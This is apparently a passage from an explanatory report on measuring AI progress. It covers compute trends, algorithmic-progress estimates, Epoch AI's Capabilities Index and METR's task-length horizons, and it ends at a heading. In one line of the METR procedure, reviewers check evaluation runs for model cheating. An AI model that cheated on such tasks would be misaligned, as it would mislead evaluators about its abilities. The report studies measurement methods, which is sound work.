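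The claim that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 refers only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, even if its final run cost less.

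Epoch AI also predicted that the dip wouldn't last, because once the later stage makes up a large part of the total, tripling it takes much more computing power. The figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, about 15 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, suggests that the prediction was right.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

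Other researchers have used different methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) related compute to a capability score drawn from many tests. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher identified the successive models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The researchers removed the effects of cheaper hardware, and looked only at open models to remove the effects of competition. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach kept the data and model size fixed.

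| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3-fold | |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | |

Ho reviews most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls it "pretty shoddy", and guesses 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The data are thin, and comparing just two models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well and used about a fifth of the compute, which works out to an annual rate of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. More elaborate statistical models avoid such results but depend on assumptions. Ho's own model was based on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time,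 and Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption means the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

What the numbers measure is also disputed. Better training data may account for much of the gain, and some of that data comes from larger models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute, but that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train BERT itself.

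*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the older type of language network they replaced, grows with scale. The researchers trained both at several sizes. To match a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much. At 2023 budgets, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else, or about 3,400-fold in total. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress of a decade might have produced only a 20-fold gain.

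If this is right, some of the apparent progress from new ideas is really the growing gains from two old ones as compute budgets rise, and measured algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the 2023 figures extrapolate across four or five further powers of ten. That deserves some suspicion, since the 3.4-month doubling trend did not continue.

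The importance of algorithms also depends on the models examined. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) broke down the improvement on a set of difficult exam-style questions. Among top models, compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated contribution of better methods, so spending explains more of the progress at the frontier. Better methods mattered much more among the smallest models that reached a modest score, and they explain more of how others could follow the frontier cheaply.

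### Aschenbrenner's chart

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a chart of past and projected effective compute in his essay series Situational Awareness. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Aschenbrenner assumed that each factor grew by about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold. He compared the models on the chart to people at different levels of education, with GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student. Extending the trend, he thought it strikingly plausible that models could do the job of an AI researcher by 2027.

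The chart's figures for training compute were rough measurements, taken from estimates like those above. Its figures for gains from algorithms rested on the much weaker evidence in the table. The school grades were Aschenbrenner's judgement, which he supported with sample outputs and exam results, but no experiment shows that a school year corresponds to a particular number of orders of magnitude.

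Gary Marcus objected that the second scale assumed the conclusion, and denied that GPT-4 was equivalent to a smart high-school student. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized this kind of forecast more generally that month. They argued that the known scaling laws predict how well a larger model will guess the next word, but not what new abilities it will have. Another difficulty is the later finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale, which means the two factors in effective compute aren't independent.

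Aschenbrenner's compute forecast has held up very well. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-6 Astra used 10²⁷, compute grew 48-fold in three and a half years, or 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, almost exactly the rate he assumed. He also expected a cluster equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips around 2026, and the largest known data centre now has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

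Nobody knows whether effective compute is on his line. Over the same three and a half years, algorithmic progress would multiply effective compute by 5 at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, or by about 3,200 at 10-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra's effective compute would then be between 250 and 150,000 times that of GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner was right to expect a large jump, since a model that helps to settle century-old problems in mathematics is beyond high school level. But a single scale of school grades no longer describes models well, because frontier models wrote research-level proofs in the same year that they played an unfamiliar board game worse than an experienced hobbyist. His date for the automated researcher is still a year away. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists signs that AI is speeding up work on OpenAI's own code, which is well short of doing a researcher's whole job.

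### How many developers can do it

The largest run shows how far one company has gone. To see how widely the ability has spread, one can count the models above a fixed threshold. The usual choice is 10²⁵ FLOP, because the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above it pose systemic risk. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 such models. Sorted by release date (or by announcement, if the developer hadn't released the model), they fall as follows:

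| Year | New models above 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025, first half | 12 |

OpenAI, Google and Inflection made the four models of 2023. The full list has twelve developers, including Mistral in France, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. The counts are uncertain, since ten of the 33 entries are speculative and Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models.

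Training a model above a fixed compute threshold gets cheaper every year, so the number of such models would rise even if the largest training runs stopped growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that only Grok-3 had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2025. It projected that about 30 models would do so by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

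Compute thresholds miss some of the strongest competitors. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below even the lower threshold, but received a slightly higher capability score from Epoch AI than Grok 4 did. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. How far such models lag behind the best closed ones is therefore a better measure of how quickly capability spreads.

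Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier as about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. For finding and exploiting security flaws, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

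The overall averages probably understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model, intentionally or not, to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

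## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to put language models from 2023 onwards on one scale. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got nearly equal ECI scores from very different amounts of training compute. No single benchmark can provide such a scale because, as Epoch AI points out, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. In late 2025 FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, was one of the hardest tests in Epoch AI's collection. Within a year OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent on it. Very hard tests also can't distinguish between weak models. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was the better model.

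The index gets around this by using models that have taken both an old test and a new one. Each such model's two scores show how much harder the new test is. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test.

### From test scores to capability

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

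score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. If all of a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer nearly all of them, so the slope is steep and the benchmark soon saturates. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions has a gentler slope and takes longer to saturate.

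Psychologists use almost the same formula to mark exams. In item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and statisticians estimate both from the whole table of answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* credits the theory with separating true ability from test difficulty, which a plain average score mixes together. When the theory fits perfectly, a person's estimated ability doesn't depend on which questions they were given. The statistics company Stata calls this property invariance in its glossary. A long-run scale for AI needs invariance because GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra have mostly taken different tests.

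Suppose an older model has taken an easy test and a hard one, while a newer model has taken only the hard one:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 12% |
| Newer model | Not taken | 73% |

Running the logistic function backwards turns each score into a gap: ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α × (C − D). A score of 73 per cent gives a gap of 1, and 12 per cent gives −2. If both slopes are 1 and the easy test's difficulty is 0, the rest follows:

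1. The older model is 1 above the easy test, so its capability is 1.
2. It is 2 below the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty is 3.
3. The newer model is 1 above the hard test, so its capability is 4.
4. On the easy test, the newer model should score σ(4), or 98 per cent.

The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the same scores would put its difficulty at 2 and the newer model at 2.5, halving the newer model's lead. Three scores aren't enough to determine the slopes, so the real calculation needs far more data. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 253 unknown numbers, choosing the values that minimized the squared errors. They left out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. They still think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost every model had scored near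 zero.

Unlike item response theory, the index uses a model's average score on each benchmark, because many developers don't publish results for individual questions. A benchmark split into two similar halves would therefore count twice, even though no question had changed.

### A scale with an arbitrary zero

Capability and difficulty affect a predicted score only through the gap between them, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves every predicted score the same. Multiplying them all by 10 also leaves the scores the same if every slope is divided by 10. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

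The paper gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the public index, and the paper's zero falls at about 87. Both scales have an arbitrary zero, as Celsius does, so GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score on the public index does not mean that it is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

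Differences between scores are more meaningful than ratios. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, because both change the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. But this equality follows from the choice of the logistic function. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, whose units also depend on modelling assumptions. Some critics think such assumptions produced the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

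Old scores also change, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole table when new results arrive. In the December 2025 table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, at 153.3 to 153.1. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

### Why one number works at all

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single capability score would be useless if they didn't. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in a group and compared the rankings in pairs. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two on mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

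Part of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from the passage of time. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary are closely related because older children are taller and know more words. Likewise, GPT-2 will score below Claude Opus 4.5, which came out six years later, on almost any benchmark. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will show higher correlations for this reason. The figures are good evidence that newer models improve on many tests together, but weaker evidence that, among models released in the same month, the best at programming is also the best at mathematics.

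In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns beyond the common one. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second was only slightly larger than expected from random numbers, and the others looked like noise. Earlier work by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* summarizes, also found that a few components explained much of the variation.

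Burnham named the second component "Claudiness". Models score high on it if they are good at computer use and simulated office work but relatively weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. This matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on programming and agents. But many models lacked scores on some tests, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the most similar models, which may have made the patterns look neater than they are.

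The common factor could reflect one underlying ability that helps models with everything, or many unrelated abilities that companies improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same scores. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

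If models have one underlying ability, a rising index would suggest that they are also improving at tasks nobody has tested. If they have many separate abilities, it would show mainly that companies are paying for progress on a long list of tasks, and models might improve more slowly at other tasks. Burnham suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, absent from the training data, follow the common factor. The board game Earthborne Rangers is close to such a test, and newer models started from higher scores on it than models from a year earlier. That favours a shared ability, though one game isn't enough to settle the question.

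Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, on which GPT-6 Astra performed unevenly. At its release, it scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Lee. The 170 means that its mathematics results were those expected of a model that scores 170 overall. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering.

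### A bend in 2024

Researchers tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated models whose rate of improvement doubled on a certain date, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method wrongly indicated an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes that other evidence can then confirm or rule out.

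When the researchers applied the method to the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just below their threshold of 2. In December 2025 Epoch AI examined this more closely. It took the 17 models that had set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, and fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to their scores.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
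|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the bend | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the bend | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI then repeated the comparison on 2,000 random samples of its data. The bent line beat a single straight line in 80 to 90 per cent of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalized the bent line for its extra complexity. The evidence is weakest at the start of the period, and Epoch AI advises caution about any score from before 2023.

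Epoch AI linked the speed-up to the rise of reasoning models. However, OpenAI released the first of these on 12 September 2024, after the interval for the bend ended. The method could explain the mismatch. If reasoning models caused a sudden jump, a fit using two lines that must meet could only match it by bending upward before the jump. Progress may also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend, and the December analysis didn't try a smooth exponential curve.

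### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) made up for this by comparing eight curves. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models and one for the others | Differs between the groups, with a possible jump |
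| Line with an optional bend | A straight line whose slope may change once | Changes at most once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ | Rises in a way that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

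A flexible curve can fit every past result closely by following noise in the data, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the records up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added the next record, refitted the curves, and repeated this through the rest of the data. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each fit.

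They did this for four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that models can complete), a new mathematics index, and a test called WeirdML. They had results for individual questions in the mathematics index, so they could use item response theory in its original form. They also repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, such as counting only major releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

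Progress on the first three measures had accelerated. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models did best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. This was not a true forecast, though, because nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to group reasoning models separately. The three results are also not independent confirmations, because the ECI includes several of the tests in the mathematics index.

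A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. In this test, models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the data could easily fail to show an acceleration even if there was one.

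Epoch AI therefore limits its finding to programming and mathematics, which dominate the three measures that accelerated. Software can check a numerical answer or run a program in seconds, and reinforcement learning can reward the model for every success. A good history essay or tactful advice is much harder to reward automatically. Companies have also prioritized programming and mathematics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks in general often leave out tasks that are hard to grade. Progress could therefore accelerate on most existing benchmarks while continuing at a steady pace on much of the work people do.

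Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, because the two shapes can be almost identical over a few years. For example, if a score starts at zero and rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year, it stays within 1.5 points of the smooth curve 4t + 2t² for the first three years, where t is the time in years.

| Year | Bent line | Smooth curve |
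|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 44 | 48 |
| 5 | 58 | 70 |

The bent line and the smooth curve never differ by more than 1.5 points in the first three years, but two years later they are 12 points apart. The 90 per cent interval for a recent frontier model extends about 3 points either way, so a couple of dozen such scores from the first three years would not be enough to distinguish the curves. The bent line describes a single speed-up that has already finished, while on the smooth curve progress keeps getting faster. Epoch AI could show that a straight line fits worse than either kind of curve, but not which kind is right.

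### The records of November 2026

When Epoch AI updated the two lines in September 2026, it found that the record score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models between March 2023 and February 2025. The reasoning line also started nearly 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower pace.

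The slower pace of non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. A year later GPT-4.5, the last model in the non-reasoning group, reached 137.6. Without GPT-4, a line fitted to the same data rises by nearly 11 points a year, and the pace of reasoning models would be about a third faster instead of more than twice as fast. GPT-4 belongs in the data because progress at the frontier really did pause after its release, but its score is uncertain by 4 or 5 points either way. Non-reasoning models seem to have sped up in early 2024, before reasoning models arrived, which would also help to explain why the estimated bend falls in April.

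Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, two days after the model's release. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. Hong (2026) confirms in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models lead the index, although neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

The September line implied a record of about 168 by then, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new score was 6 points above the line, about five months ahead of schedule, and near the top of that interval. Over the summer, no new model had beaten the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 scored in June.

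Some of the 6 points may come from recalculation. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's analysis but 169 in the November newsletter. If new data raised the scores of other recent models too, the line should now be higher and the gap smaller. The index doesn't show why the record rose, so it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's reports that AI has sped up its own research. The September line reaches 174 in April 2027. If no model scores higher before then, the average pace since September 2024 will be back to about 14 points a year.

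## METR's task-length chart

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress in hours, which are easier for a newcomer to understand than the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

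METR chose length as its measure because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents often have the skill for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long a model can work unaided. An agent that completes the task typically does so several times faster than a person.

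### From timed experts to a curve

The original test had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that this range lets one test compare models released years apart, which an ordinary benchmark can't do once it saturates. Each task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them. Debugging a complicated program is a better example of a long task, because each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

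METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.)
2. A model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it run programs and use other tools. Automatic tests decide whether it succeeded, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
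3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve is the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that human working time now supplies the difficulty of each task. If h is the 50 per cent horizon and t is the length of a task, then

chance of success = σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

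The slope β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long. For an imaginary model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these chances:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80 per cent horizon is the task length t at which σ equals 0.8, which happens when β × log₂(h ÷ t) equals 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the 80 per cent horizon is about a fifth of two hours, or 24 minutes. If the slope were 1.2, it would be 54 minutes. Two models with the same 50 per cent horizon can therefore differ a lot in how reliable they are on shorter tasks.

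According to METR, a model's 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original test. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had varying results on the rest.

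### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of finishing then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

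chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Setting the success probability to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. The 90 per cent horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99 per cent horizon one sixty-ninth.

METR has published both horizons for many models, so anyone can check the prediction. The forum user tdo (2025) collected the pairs for GPT-5 and o3 in *tdko's Shortform*, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

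| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon on Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 12 seconds | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 77 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | 14½ hours | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

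The prediction is close for two of the six models and too high for the other four, by more than a factor of four for the last one. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake that affected these numbers. The pair for Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently dates from after the correction, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the gap doesn't seem to come only from the mistake. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives some 2026 models 16 hours or more at 50 per cent and 3 to 4 hours at 80 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent one.

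GPT-5's results on individual tasks are stronger evidence against a single failure rate. If the same rate applied to every task, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds on each attempt at a task of about two hours, and six attempts would all have succeeded or all have failed on only 3 to 7 per cent of such tasks. The actual share was about two thirds. The model is suited to some tasks and not others, whatever their length, and mixing the two kinds produces a flatter curve than Ord's, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Ord's formula is still useful for a first estimate of the 80 per cent horizon from the 50 per cent horizon, but the true figure is usually lower.

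### From two seconds to sixteen hours

GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, has a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues attribute the rise since then mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

In January 2026 METR replaced the test with a larger one, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 that had proved faulty or confusing, and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

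| Model | Year | 50% horizon, original test | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds | |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
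| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | | 16 hours or more |

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 14½ hours. In March 2026 it found a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep, and correcting it lowered the estimate to 12 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the test couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The test had saturated after little more than three months because it contained too few tasks that the best models couldn't do.

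The doubling time depends on the period and on the test:

| Period | Original test | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original scores for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On both versions of the test, growth is faster when measured from a later starting date. This agrees with Epoch AI's finding that progress on the time horizon had accelerated. But the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, because it lowered the scores of the GPT-4 models and raised those of the newest ones. METR thinks the two versions measure slightly different things because the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers version 1.1 the better test. With the March correction, that version gives a doubling time since 2023 of 129 days, or just over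 four months, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158 days.

### Few long tasks

METR calculates its error bars by bootstrapping. It draws a random set of tasks from the test, allowing repeats, fits the curve again, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. For most models, the 95 per cent interval has run from about half the estimate to about double. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original test, it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, because the model succeeded on most of the tasks and only a few hard ones determined the task length at which the curve fell. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about the original test, counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time. Success on one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

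In a note for METR nine months after the paper, Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main developers, admitted having no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the measured horizon. On the same original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old software and 78 with the new.

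He defends the chart by saying it was meant to measure the slope over several years, which errors of this size hardly affect. The arithmetic supports him. Going from 2 seconds in February 2019 to 12 hours in February 2026 takes 14.4 doublings in 84 months, or one every 5.8 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were 6 hours or 24, the doubling time would be 6.3 or 5.5 months. The same error matters much more over short periods. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with a horizon 1.2 doublings longer. If that comparison is off by a factor of two, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.2 doublings, so the chart is no use for judging progress over a few months.

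### The human stopwatch

METR's task times leave out people who failed. Suppose four experts attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 and 8 hours, and two give up after 10. The geometric mean of the successes is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, even though half the experts hadn't finished after 10. Kwa explains that METR ignored the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Counting them would raise the estimated task times, and therefore the models' horizons. Using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric one would add about 25 per cent.

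Other choices lengthen the measured times. METR's experts start each task unfamiliar with the program, like a new employee or a freelancer, so they take longer than someone who already knew it. METR therefore thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals take in their usual work. Top engineers, such as those at the AI companies, would also be faster than the people METR hired.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with these uncertainties included. Counting the failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two experts would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

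Errors in METR's task lengths would not affect the growth trend if they were similar across the whole test. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, and the line on a logarithmic chart would move down without changing its slope. The errors could distort the trend only if they grow or shrink with the length of the task. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. Kwa reports a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

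Such an error could substantially change the measured pace of progress. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 2 hours to 12, doubling every 3.9 months. If METR's estimates for the long tasks were double the correct values but those for two-hour tasks were right, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 hours and the doubling time would be 6.3 months, close to the long-run average. A related possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger experts, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

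The chart also has a weakness among the short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the 228 tasks, found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in a model's ability moves it a long way up the chart. GPT-4 was at the lower end of the range, which may partly explain why its estimate fell so much when METR changed the tasks.

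### Tidy tasks

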